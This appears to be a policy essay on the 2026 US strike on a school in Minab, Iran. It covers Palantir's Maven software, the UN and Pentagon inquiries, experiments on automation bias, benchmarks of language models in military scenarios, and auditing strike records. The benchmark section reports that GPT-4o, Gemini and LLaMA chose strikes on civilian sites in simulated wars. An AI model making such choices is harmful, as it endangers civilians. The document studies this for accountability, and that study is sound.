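Two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data that goes into Maven, but said users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information about potential targets, though the officials did not know why they expected this.

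One possible reason is that Maven combines so many sources of data that a user could easily assume it would also detect when two of them disagreed. But at Minab, the 2019 note was in a tool with no link to the target database. If Maven had no link to that tool either, it could not have detected that the note and the database disagreed.

Palantir's position is therefore plausible as a statement about its contract, and the officials' account does not describe a malfunction. If the company left the checking to the government and the government's staff relied on the software to do it, nobody was checking. It is unclear from the officials' account whether Palantir knew that users expected this check, and whether it told them that they were wrong. Its employees could have learned of the misunderstanding, since they include several former senior military officials, and some of its staff are based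 at Central Command's headquarters in Tampa to keep the software running.

### The UN mission's findings

On 17 September 2026 the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had carried out the strike and that it amounted to the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Such missions usually apply this standard of proof, which is lower than a criminal court's. The mission identified the attacker largely from the weapons. Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* reports that the United States is the only party to the war that has Tomahawks.

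The mission found that US forces had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military objective, which Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires. It considered the building "clearly identifiable" as civilian and wrote that the failure "went beyond negligence". The years of satellite images and the school's website support the finding on verification, because checking either would have cost little compared with two cruise missiles. The attack was also planned, and the building was fixed, so the attackers could not say that the target had appeared suddenly and left them only minutes to decide.

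The mission also concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact" and was not hit by a stray missile, partly because US forces hit it more than once. This does not show that they meant to kill schoolchildren, because they may not have known that the building was a school. Sending two missiles to the same coordinates is equally consistent with planners wrongly believing that it was a Guard facility.

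The mission referred to recklessness in discussing the attackers' state of mind, and pointed to statements and actions by President Trump and Hegseth that dismissed practices for avoiding civilian harm. Such statements are evidence about the policy staff were working under, but weaker evidence of what the people who approved this target knew. CNN's report that commanders ignored warnings about old intelligence would be more direct evidence of recklessness, if the Pentagon's investigation confirms it.

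The mission reached the same legal conclusion about a second strike that day, on a sports centre in Lamerd, where 22 people died. Central Command denies carrying out that attack (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*).

The United States had not answered the mission's requests for information and meetings. The White House and the Pentagon did not immediately respond when Lotz asked about the mission's findings. The Defense Department declined to comment to the Los Angeles Times, and a senior administration official told the newspaper that "the United States does not target civilians."

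### The Pentagon report that has not appeared

Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. By early March, a preliminary review had found this likely. Public statements have been vaguer. Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the attack "correlated" with a US strike. Trump said in June that "mistakes are made", but on 14 July he told Fox News that he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

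A general from outside Central Command has led the full investigation, which began in March. The general submitted findings to Central Command in April, according to the CNN report in The Jerusalem Post, but the command wanted to examine the causes further because the mistakes went back years. CNN's sources said Central Command had "locked down" the interviews with service members and let only a few officers see them. Commanders still choosing targets in Iran therefore could not learn from the interviews.

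The military also held back a separate intelligence review, the third phase of its damage assessment after a strike. Staff completed the first two phases within a week, which covered basic questions such as whether the missiles had hit the intended target. In the third phase, analysts, usually from the DIA, study all the available intelligence to work out what happened and how it affected the wider operation. As of early July nobody had ordered that phase, although it almost always follows a strike of this importance.

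CNN's sources gave two explanations. One said the DIA could not conduct its review while an independent investigation was under way. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when a third-phase assessment contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. The DIA's director, Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. An independent investigation is an ordinary reason for a delay, but it would not explain why Central Command kept the interviews from officers planning further strikes.

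On 13 July lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By September officials were saying that the report had been nearly complete for months. In October The Straits Times carried a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told some personnel they intended to withhold the Pentagon's report until after the congressional elections at the earliest (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). The Pentagon's official position was that the investigation was continuing. Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the delay "disgraceful", and Mark Esper, a defence secretary in Trump's first term, said that the military should acknowledge its mistakes and fix them.

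The report had still not appeared by early December 2026, after the elections. A Russian summary of an article in The Atlantic, dated 22 November, says that the Pentagon had not named the causes of the strike. It also says that in early March Hegseth's office stopped supporting congressional visits to Central Command's region unless he approved them personally, and that the Pentagon turned down requests from senators of both parties to visit bases.

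The Minab investigation is easy to confuse with another that became public around that time. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* describes a heavily redacted Army report of nearly 400 pages on an Iranian attack in Kuwait that killed six American soldiers on 1 March. The Army had not published that report either, but it had briefed the soldiers' families, in one case for about three hours.

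Congress may be able to apply more pressure in 2027. Democrats will control both chambers by wide margins and have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The annual defence bill would compel the Pentagon to hand over the Minab report, but the same article describes the bill's future as uncertain.

The Pentagon responded more fully to an earlier strike. In October 2015, US aircraft destroyed a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. President Obama apologised to the organisation's president, and an internal inquiry led to administrative punishments for 16 service members. Truthout's *US Strikes on an Iranian Wedding Killed 5* mentions the Kunduz case in its account of a strike on 1 September 2026 on Kuhestak, a town 31 miles south of Minab. Vice President JD Vance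 promised a government investigation into the Kuhestak deaths, but Truthout found no sign of one.

### The argument for more automation

Semafor's Reed Albergotti argued in March that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. He wrote that software can read far more than a human analyst, and that a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have prevented the disaster. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts also want more automation. They propose a program that would compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person for review.

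After the strike, Palantir added similar functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the functions had already caught some anomalies. There are no public figures on how many of these were real errors or how many errors the functions missed. The change makes it harder to defend the earlier design by arguing that such a check was impractical.

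Software that flags outdated entries among planned targets is easier to justify than software that proposes targets, because a false alarm does much less harm. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 planned targets have dangerously outdated entries, and that a program flags 9 of these and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. Staff would receive about 59 warnings, of which only 15 percent would be right. That precision would be terrible in a list of people to attack, but here staff would only be rechecking targets. If each warning took an hour to check, about 59 hours of work would keep nine wrong sites off the strike list.

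Such a program needs evidence that does not come from the original entry. Other military files copied from the same source would simply match the target database. Public maps are more independent, but they can miss a school in a small town, and a government could list a false school to protect a real base. A warning should therefore prompt a new review of the site, not automatically remove it from the list. Staff would also need to remember that the absence of a warning proves little, or the program could encourage the same overreliance that investigators described at Central Command.

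Better detection also would not fix the failure to pass on the 2019 note. A person had already noticed the change at Minab without any new AI, and an ordinary link between two databases might have carried that observation to the people choosing targets. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had been neglected as a career and had withered while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that even in 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. Those people would have to respond to the program's warnings, and if CNN's sources are right, commanders preparing for this war went ahead despite warnings about old intelligence.

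## Experiments on human review and on language models as advisers

According to officials, some Central Command staff trusted Maven to do a check before the Minab strike, but it was not doing one. Militaries usually answer worries about such software by pointing out that a person approves each strike. That approval protects civilians only if the person can recognise a wrong recommendation and is willing to reject it. Researchers have begun to test whether people do.

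Reviewers may accept bad advice from a machine (automation bias) or reject good advice because it came from a machine (algorithm aversion). *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) illustrates algorithm aversion with the US cruiser Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew overruled it under extreme stress.

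### A robot that disagreed at random

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond to bad advice from a robot. In a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight grey images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, then participants answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could be wrong. Its opinions were random, and it disagreed with participants half the time.

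| | In the laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Answers still correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Some of the reversals corrected wrong answers by luck, and people whose first answer was right were less likely to change it. The robot's appearance made little difference. Online, people reversed 67.9 percent of their answers when an animated humanoid disagreed and 65.1 percent when a plain machine showed its verdict in a text box. The second setup looks more like targeting software.

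Giving way to the robot was less foolish than it seems. Suppose a person is right with probability a, an adviser is independently right with probability b, and they disagree about a question with two possible answers. The probability that the adviser is the one who is right is

b(1 − a) / (b(1 − a) + a(1 − b)).

Suppose a person and an adviser disagree on a question with two possible answers, and their errors are independent. If the person is right 65 percent of the time and the adviser 80 percent, the adviser has a 68 percent chance of being right in that disagreement, and the person should switch. If the adviser is only guessing, the chance falls to 35 percent. The online participants rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, so switching made sense given what they believed. Nobody had told them how accurate the robot was, and they never learned whether their answers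 were correct. Reviewers who do not know a targeting system's precision are in a similar position.

None of the participants were military staff, and Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real threat detection. The researchers also did not test a group with a human adviser, so the results do not show that people defer more to a robot than to a colleague.

### Identifying aircraft: the public and West Point cadets

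Horowitz and Kahn (2023) compared AI and human advisers in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants had 10 seconds, or 7 in the harder rounds, and part of the aircraft was hidden. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The instructions described each adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

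People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds in which they received advice. They followed a well-tested human slightly more readily than a well-tested AI, but preferred the AI when both were still in testing. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least AI background, 25 percent for those in the middle of the range, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident.

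The curve measures reliance on AI, which is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. Most participants also had good reason to want help, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in untimed practice rounds, barely better than guessing.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. When the researchers analysed only the trials with wrong advice, the estimates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested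 adviser as for one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this figure is doubtful. They write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant. However, 702 people doing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in 45 percent of them, would produce about 1,580 trials in total, and the researchers counted 1,592. They therefore seem to have included trials in which the AI agreed with the participant. Someone who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. The same problem would make the figures for wrong advice too low, because nobody can give way to an adviser who agrees with them. It would not explain the cadets' advantage, since they were better at the task and so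 had more correct answers that they could abandon.

The reason for that advantage is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that it comes from military training and education about AI, but in their analysis neither AI background nor skill in the practice rounds predicted who would follow wrong advice. The Army's selection of cadets or the three years between the two surveys could also explain it. The cadets had not yet served as officers. Earlier surveys of military samples, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people trusted AI in principle but were cautious about its use. Those surveys recorded attitudes, which may not match what people do when a machine contradicts them.

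A smaller experiment illustrates that mismatch. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work with an adviser for three months in a simulated command centre. The adviser was a talking robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. The cadets then had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war, with options ranging from about six million soldiers dying to about four million civilians dying.

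The adviser first recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Almost half of the cadets changed their answer, 20 of the 41 advised by a robot and 10 of the 21 advised by a person. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. Some cadets wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, but as a group the cadets changed their answers about as often for the robot as for the person. Some may have changed only because the researchers asked again. Every cadet received advice, so there was no comparison group. The dilemma is closer to a proportionality judgment, where the facts may be clear and the officer has to decide how much harm is too much. The cadets did not have to identify targets.

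### From the laboratory to a targeting cell

People in these experiments had the final say and still gave up sound judgments because of worthless advice, so a human signature on a target file does not prove that anyone judged the target independently. These experiments are not enough to predict how many wrong targets would get past reviewers in a real headquarters. Of every 100 wrong targets, about 8 would get through at the cadets' rate of 8.3 percent, and about 60 at a rate like the one in the robot experiments. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of that gap, and a real review differs from both tasks.

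Unlike the participants, targeting staff can open a file, request another image or ask a colleague, and they may have years of practice. These advantages should make them harder to mislead, provided they have time to use them.

Other differences could make real reviewers more vulnerable. Everyone in these experiments gave an answer before hearing the advice, whereas a reviewer with a machine-generated list sees the recommendation first and may never form a separate view. Holbrook and colleagues propose making people deliberate before they see an AI's recommendation. They cite work by Buçinca and colleagues in which similar measures reduced overtrust, though the task was planning healthy meals.

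The advice in the aircraft experiments was also wrong half the time. A targeting system that is right 90 percent of the time gives its users long runs of good advice. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Improving the software may therefore make reviewers worse at catching the errors that remain.

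Experiments on individuals also leave out the orders that staff work under. If commanders accept a 20-second check, as officers said happened with Lavender, even a careful reviewer has little chance to check properly. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of such brief checks were probably wrong. They cite Elizabeth Dwoskin's later reporting in The Washington Post and attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. On either account, testing the reviewers alone would miss a decision that commanders made.

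A command could get a more useful figure from its own exercises. It could mix 50 false targets into a list of 1,000, have its usual staff review the list at their usual pace, and count how many of the false targets they caught. If they caught 40, the 95 percent confidence interval for their detection rate would run from about 67 to 89 percent. The figure would still come from an exercise, but one that used the command's own staff, software and workload.

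### How much checking 20 reviewers can do

The time available for each check is easy to calculate. If R reviewers are on duty for H hours and have to make k separate checks on each of N targets, each check can last on average

60RH / (Nk) minutes.

Suppose that 20 reviewers have 24 hours to examine 1,000 targets. If all of them work without rest, they have 28.8 minutes for each target. If they work 12-hour shifts, with ten on duty at a time, they have 14.4 minutes. If each target then needs three checks, for example of its identity, the surrounding civilians and the age of the intelligence, each check gets 4.8 minutes. These are averages, and targets may arrive in bursts. If 300 arrive in one hour, the ten people on duty have two minutes for each.

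A team of 20 is realistic, since Whitworth, whose agency ran Maven's image recognition, described a team that size. Software can do much of the work of moving and sorting information, but people still need time to read a file critically.

A longer schedule helps more than faster reading. If the same 20 people start early and spend 30 eight-hour days on the list, they have 288 minutes for each target, or 96 minutes for each of the three checks. The review before Minab was therefore compressed partly because of a choice about timing. But early checks go out of date, so staff would need to save some time to check again shortly before the attack.

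Reviewers can also spend more time on some targets than on others. Ten people on duty around the clock have 14,400 minutes a day. If they spend five minutes on each of 800 isolated military sites, they have 52 minutes for each of the 200 sites near homes or public buildings. The method depends on sorting the targets correctly. If staff sorted them by the labels in the database, a school that the database listed as part of a naval base might get only five minutes.

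Commanders could instead decide how long a proper review takes and limit the list to the number of targets their staff can review. If each of the three checks takes 20 minutes, ten people on duty around the clock can review 240 targets a day. A commander who wants 1,000 reviewed in a day must have about 42 people on duty or wait longer for the reviews.

### The Kabul strike and errors without a machine's advice

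Extra time does not guarantee a better decision, and people misidentify targets without prompting from an algorithm. A US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 killed ten civilians, including Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker whom US forces had mistaken for an Islamic State militant. Airwars (2023) describes the military's inquiry into the strike, of which The New York Times published 66 partly redacted pages.

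People watching video of Ahmadi's car took his driving as a sign that he was a militant. One official told the inquiry that the careful way he loaded the car also contributed to the decision to strike. He was running errands around the city and collecting water for people who needed aid. Trees and a courtyard overhang blocked part of the view and hid civilians. After the missile hit, a second explosion seemed to confirm that the car had carried munitions, but officials later thought a propane or gas tank was the more likely cause.

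This looks like confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. Weak signs can also appear to add up to a strong case. Suppose intelligence has narrowed a search to 100 cars, one of which carries a bomb, and an analyst sees one driver do five suspicious things. If each act is three times as likely from a bomber as from anyone else, and the acts are independent, the odds that this driver is the bomber rise from 1 to 99 to 243 to 99, a probability of 71 percent. But if all five acts are part of one ordinary job, such as delivering water, they count as a single sign, and the odds rise only to 3 to 99, a probability of about 3 percent.

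Airwars found similar mistakes in declassified files on the war against Islamic State. In Ramadi in 2015, observers saw a person dragging "an unknown heavy object". The object was a child, who died in the strike. A later review on a 62-inch television showed a second, smaller person. In Raqqa in 2016, coalition forces watched a building for six hours and wrongly concluded that the people there had weapons and tactical vests. The strike killed at least seven civilians. Watching for longer did not help because the observers had no other evidence to check their interpretation against.

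These cases weaken any argument that compares software with an ideal human reviewer. A program that marked the figure in Ramadi as a possible child could have saved a life. But the files can't be used to calculate a human error rate, because they cover only strikes that led to allegations of civilian harm, not the many identifications that nobody questioned. To find out whether software does better, researchers would have to test people and programs on the same cases, including some in which suspicious behaviour turned out to be innocent.

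### Language models choosing targets

A language model can recommend what to do about the objects a classifier marks. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested three general-purpose models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. He lists all three companies as having US defence contracts.

In each simulation, six invented countries fought an air conflict over 14 turns, with the same model making the decisions for all six. On each turn, a country picked three actions from a menu of 30, which included diplomatic messages and strikes on military, civilian and dual-use sites. Dual-use sites, such as bridges and power stations, serve both civilians and armed forces. The civilian sites included a hospital and a refugee camp. Each model played 30 simulations.

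| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

A simulation contains up to 252 choices (three actions per turn for each of six countries, over 14 turns), so even LLaMA-3.1 chose civilian targets in only about 1.4 percent of them. The only statistically clear difference in the number of civilian strikes was between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5. The models did not differ clearly on dual-use targets, which an attacker may sometimes lawfully strike.

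The models' choices became more harmful as the conflicts went on. Drinkall assigned each kind of civilian or dual-use strike an expected number of civilian deaths, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. The estimate for each kind of strike is the mean of only three past events, so the trend is more informative than the totals. Testing a model on one isolated recommendation would not reveal this trend.

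The results are a poor guide to how a model would behave as an adviser in a headquarters. The models governed countries instead of advising people, and nobody could reject their choices. The menu of actions included a strike on a hospital, which a real planning tool might exclude. The benchmark compares models with one another and not with officers, who might also escalate over 14 turns. Drinkall thinks some of the risks could persist in models retrained for military use, but he did not test any such models.

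### Knowing the rule and applying it

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested language models with 519 multiple-choice questions based on US texts on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Language models drafted the questions and people checked them. Scores ranged from 81.1 percent for Mistral 7B to 95.4 percent for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. With three options per question, guessing would score about 33 percent.

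The models were more reliable at spotting facts in a scenario, such as signs of hostile intent, than at weighing competing values or applying proportionality under uncertainty. Johns and colleagues do not score these stages separately, so the size of the difference is unknown. The models rarely refused outright to answer. Qwen 3 Next 80B refused most often, on nine questions, and words such as "engage" seemed to trigger some models' filters against violence.

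Even the proportionality questions may be easier than the real task. One sample question describes an attack expected to kill 15 civilians for a significant military advantage. The correct option restates the rules on proportionality and precautions, so a model can choose it by recognising those rules, without deciding whether 15 deaths would be excessive. Another sample question concerns the financial disclosures of generals and admirals, so part of the overall score is unrelated to targeting.

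GPT-4o was tested in both experiments. It tied for the top score on the written rules but chose at least one civilian target in about a third of Drinkall's simulations. The tests differ too much to compare directly, but a model that scores well on the first can still choose civilian targets in the second.

ARMOR includes some newer models than Drinkall's study, such as GPT-5 Mini, which scored 94.3 percent, and Claude 4.5 Haiku, which scored 93.1 percent. Both are among their companies' smaller models. Neither benchmark covers the largest models released in 2026, which may score differently.

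Johns and colleagues recommend a separate program that checks a model's output against doctrine and refers uncertain cases to a person. Suppose it referred 300 of 1,000 proposed targets a day to the ten reviewers on duty. They would have 48 minutes for each, more than three times as long as they would have if they reviewed all 1,000. Many of those cases would depend on proportionality, and the reviewers would have to judge the harm for themselves after seeing the model's recommendation.

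## Auditing a strike and assigning responsibility for its errors

Someone investigating a real strike may not know what the human reviewer saw, what the machine advised or which answer was right, all of which researchers know in experiments on human review. The investigator may be able to establish that the wrong person was killed, but not what went wrong or who should be held responsible.

### One death, four explanations

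In a hypothetical case, an army is searching for truck-mounted rocket launchers. A missile hits a truck in a yard and kills the driver, who was delivering drainage pipes. Neighbours publish photographs of the wreck, and the army accepts that the truck was not a launcher. The strike file contains a single line: "Target 417, rocket launcher, score 0.83, approved 14.02, struck 14.20."

That line is consistent with a data error. The software may have scored an image taken nine days earlier, when a launcher was parked in the yard. In that case, the classifier was right about the image, but the launcher had since left.

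If the image was only an hour old and showed the pipe truck, the mistake was a model error. The classifier misread the image, perhaps because its developers had trained it on very few pipe trucks.

In an interface error, the software's results are correct but the screen misleads the user. The classifier might have scored the object 0.83 as a heavy truck and 0.31 as a launcher. If the analyst had set the map to show possible launchers, and the screen displayed each object's highest score without its label, the object would have looked to him like a launcher with a score of 0.83.

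Suppose instead that a commander who wanted more targets had lowered the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 that morning and told staff not to wait for a second sensor, and that tests had shown a third of the candidates scoring between 0.8 and 0.9 were not launchers. In that case the software performed as the tests predicted, and the death resulted from a command error.

| Error | What would reveal it | What would help prevent another |
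|---|---|---|
| Data | The date of the image | A new image before each attack |
| Model | The image and the classifier that scored it | Training on pipe trucks |
| Interface | A copy of the screen and the full set of scores | A display that labels each score |
| Command | The day's orders and changes to the threshold | The old threshold and a second sensor |

One strike can have several causes. With a full record, an investigator can test each cause by changing it, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the strike would still have happened. Suppose the classifier misread the truck and the commander had also lowered the threshold. Better training would have reduced the score, and the old threshold would have excluded a score of 0.83, so either change could have saved the driver. It would make no sense to divide the blame for his death into 60 percent for the software and 40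 percent for the commander. An investigator who finds the classifier's mistake still has reason to look for others.

### What the record should contain

| Record | What is lost without it |
|---|---|
| Version of the software and of each model | Nobody can reproduce the score |
| Inputs, with their dates and sources | Old data and a misread image look the same |
| Score and threshold | Nobody can tell whether the candidate barely qualified or whether someone had lowered the threshold |
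| What the screen showed | Staff who ignored a warning look the same as staff who never received one |
| Alternatives that staff rejected | Nobody can tell how often reviewers disagreed with the software |
| Who approved the target, and how long they took | A careful review looks the same as a formality, and investigators may question the wrong people |
| Later evidence from the ground | Nobody can tell whether there was an error at all |

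An investigator can't tell from a saved score alone why the model produced it. Browne and Bailey warn that tracing how a complex neural network gets from an input to an output can be functionally impossible. But an investigator who has the original image and the exact version of the model can edit the pipes out of the image and run the model on it again. If the score falls from 0.83 to 0.2, the classifier had probably treated the pipes as launch tubes.

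Approval times alone also don't show how carefully an officer reviewed a target. An officer who approved a target 20 seconds after opening the file cannot have studied it then, though he may have studied it the day before. If the file was open for half an hour, he may have been away from his desk. A log of which images and documents he opened is better evidence.

Records of rejected candidates help auditors judge how carefully staff reviewed the targets they approved. If staff rejected 200 of the last 1,000 candidates and gave reasons, their approval of Target 417 was probably a real decision. If they rejected none, either the list was extraordinarily good or nobody was reviewing it properly. The Israeli army reportedly discarded its intelligence on rejected candidates before 2021, so it would have lost this evidence too.

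Most of the record would take little storage. At an assumed 50 megabytes per target for images and screenshots, the 13,000 targets that US forces hit in the first 38 days of the war on Iran would take up 650 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Drone video would need far more space. Written reasons would be a greater burden than storage because they take up reviewers' time. At 30 seconds per target, writing reasons for 1,000 targets would take a little over eight hours in total, or 25 minutes for each of 20 reviewers.

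Someone outside the unit that carried out the strike should also hold a copy, since the unit could delete or tidy its own.

### Why investigators often cannot use the record

Some secrecy is justified, because a published target profile would show an enemy what to disguise and a list of inputs could expose an informant. A military inspector with clearance can still read a secret file, but the victim's family usually cannot see any of it. The journalist Ahmad Zaidan lost his lawsuit over SKYNET because he could not plausibly connect its list to a kill list, and the government would have held any record of such a connection.

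Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* describes a similar problem after the 2021 Kabul drone strike. The Pentagon's inspector general cited confirmation bias but kept the report secret and refused to disclose "methods, sources, tactics, techniques and procedures". The article raises the possibility that software had matched the loading of water jugs to a pattern from past car bombings, but concedes that this is impossible to know. The public information about the military's inquiry suggests that people misread the video. Because of the secrecy, outsiders cannot rule out a software error, even if that suspicion is wrong. Wood and colleagues acknowledge that they had to make educated guesses about some classified systems.

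The software may also change before anyone examines it. Suppose nobody saved the score for Target 417, and developers retrained the classifier on pipe trucks a month after the strike. The new version scores the old image at 0.4. An investigator who didn't know about the retraining would conclude that the analyst had negligently approved a weak candidate, when the error was the original model's.

Maven was changing in this way after the Minab strike. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an article by Brian Hudson for the website Foreign Policy In Focus, cites a March 2026 Reuters report that Palantir had to remove Anthropic's technology from Maven. Palantir also added new checks on target data after the strike. The Pentagon's full investigation began in March, so investigators would have needed a preserved copy of the February version to test what users had seen.

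When several companies supply parts of one product, each may keep its own logs. The image-recognition company might file the pipe truck under an image number, while the map company files it under a target number. Unless the two systems share an identifier, an investigator has to match the entries by time and place. In the interface error, both companies could truthfully claim that their own part had worked, because the classifier produced the right scores and the map displayed the highest one, as designed. Someone therefore has to be responsible for testing the parts together.

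Many inquiries never examine the role of targeting software because they have a different purpose. Airwars found in its work on the al-Qaim strike that US assessments of civilian harm do not cover the technology that selected the target. Adding a question to the standard form about whether software found, ranked or located the target, and which version was used, would at least prompt someone to check.

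An inquiry normally starts with an allegation of civilian harm, so an error that nobody reports goes uncounted. Suppose 1,000 strikes kill one person each and 100 of the dead are civilians. Relatives or journalists report 30 of the civilian deaths, and the military accepts 15 of the reports. The official error rate is then 1.5 percent, although the true rate is 10 percent.

Errors are harder to find if the military presumes that the dead were fighters. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age men in a strike zone as combatants unless explicit intelligence proved otherwise after their deaths. Under such a rule, if software wrongly marks a man as a fighter and a strike kills him, the military records the strike as a success. If developers then train the next version of the software on those records, they teach it the same mistake.

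A military could better estimate its error rate by investigating a random sample of its strikes, whether or not anyone had complained about them. If investigators examined 100 strikes and found that 10 had hit the wrong person, the 95 percent confidence interval for the error rate would be about 5 to 18 percent. They might be unable to visit sites in enemy territory, so they would have to record some cases as unresolved rather than correct.

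### The US rules in late 2026

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020. One is that its systems should be "traceable", meaning that relevant staff should understand the technology and that the department should use auditable methods, data sources and documentation. The principle does not specify what to record for each strike or how long to keep the record, and it gives people outside the department no right to see it.

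A newer instruction is more specific, but it governs only the writing of software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since 8 September 2026 software teams have had to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. If a programmer uses AI to write part of a targeting map, there should be a record of which model wrote it, but the instruction does not require anyone to record which model marked a truck on that map.

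The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's standard notice for AI-generated intelligence comes closer to what an investigator needs. But the investigator would not be able to tell a data error from a model error unless the notice also gave the version, the score and the date of the input. The notice also covers only the agency's products, not everything a command's own software later does with them.

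Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that a person may judge the surroundings and launch a weapon that then operates autonomously, because the policy does not require manual control. Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before its use in operations, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for an "urgent military need". The defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days, with its rationale and expected duration.

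The directive largely doesn't cover decision-support systems. A program that proposes a building for attack doesn't engage the target itself, so it can influence thousands of strikes without the reviews that a single autonomous drone would need. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, a deadline that fell in early September.

Legal reviews of new weapons have a similar limit. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only ranks targets is a "means or method of warfare". Any review that does take place assesses how the weapon is likely to be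 used, and its conclusions may no longer hold after the software is retrained.

The Pentagon has also been trying to shorten these reviews. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo of 28 September 2026 on weapons that shoot down drones. Under the memo, lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and equipment that is not a weapon, such as a passive sensor, will not face extensive review. Anyone who rejects a request for a counter-drone system must sign an explanation. Commanders facing drone attacks have good reason to want quick answers, but a sensor that supplies a false track can contribute to a wrongful shot even though it isn't a weapon.

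### The defence bill and disclosure

Congress could close some of these gaps through the annual defence bill. The House passed its version for 2027 by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Hudson writes that the House committee's draft would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that support or materially influence target development and engagement recommendations, so the policy would cover decision support. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the draft would also give the Pentagon a year to write procedures for identifying the people responsible for authorising, supervising and terminating the use of force. MeriTalk reports that the bill would also create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

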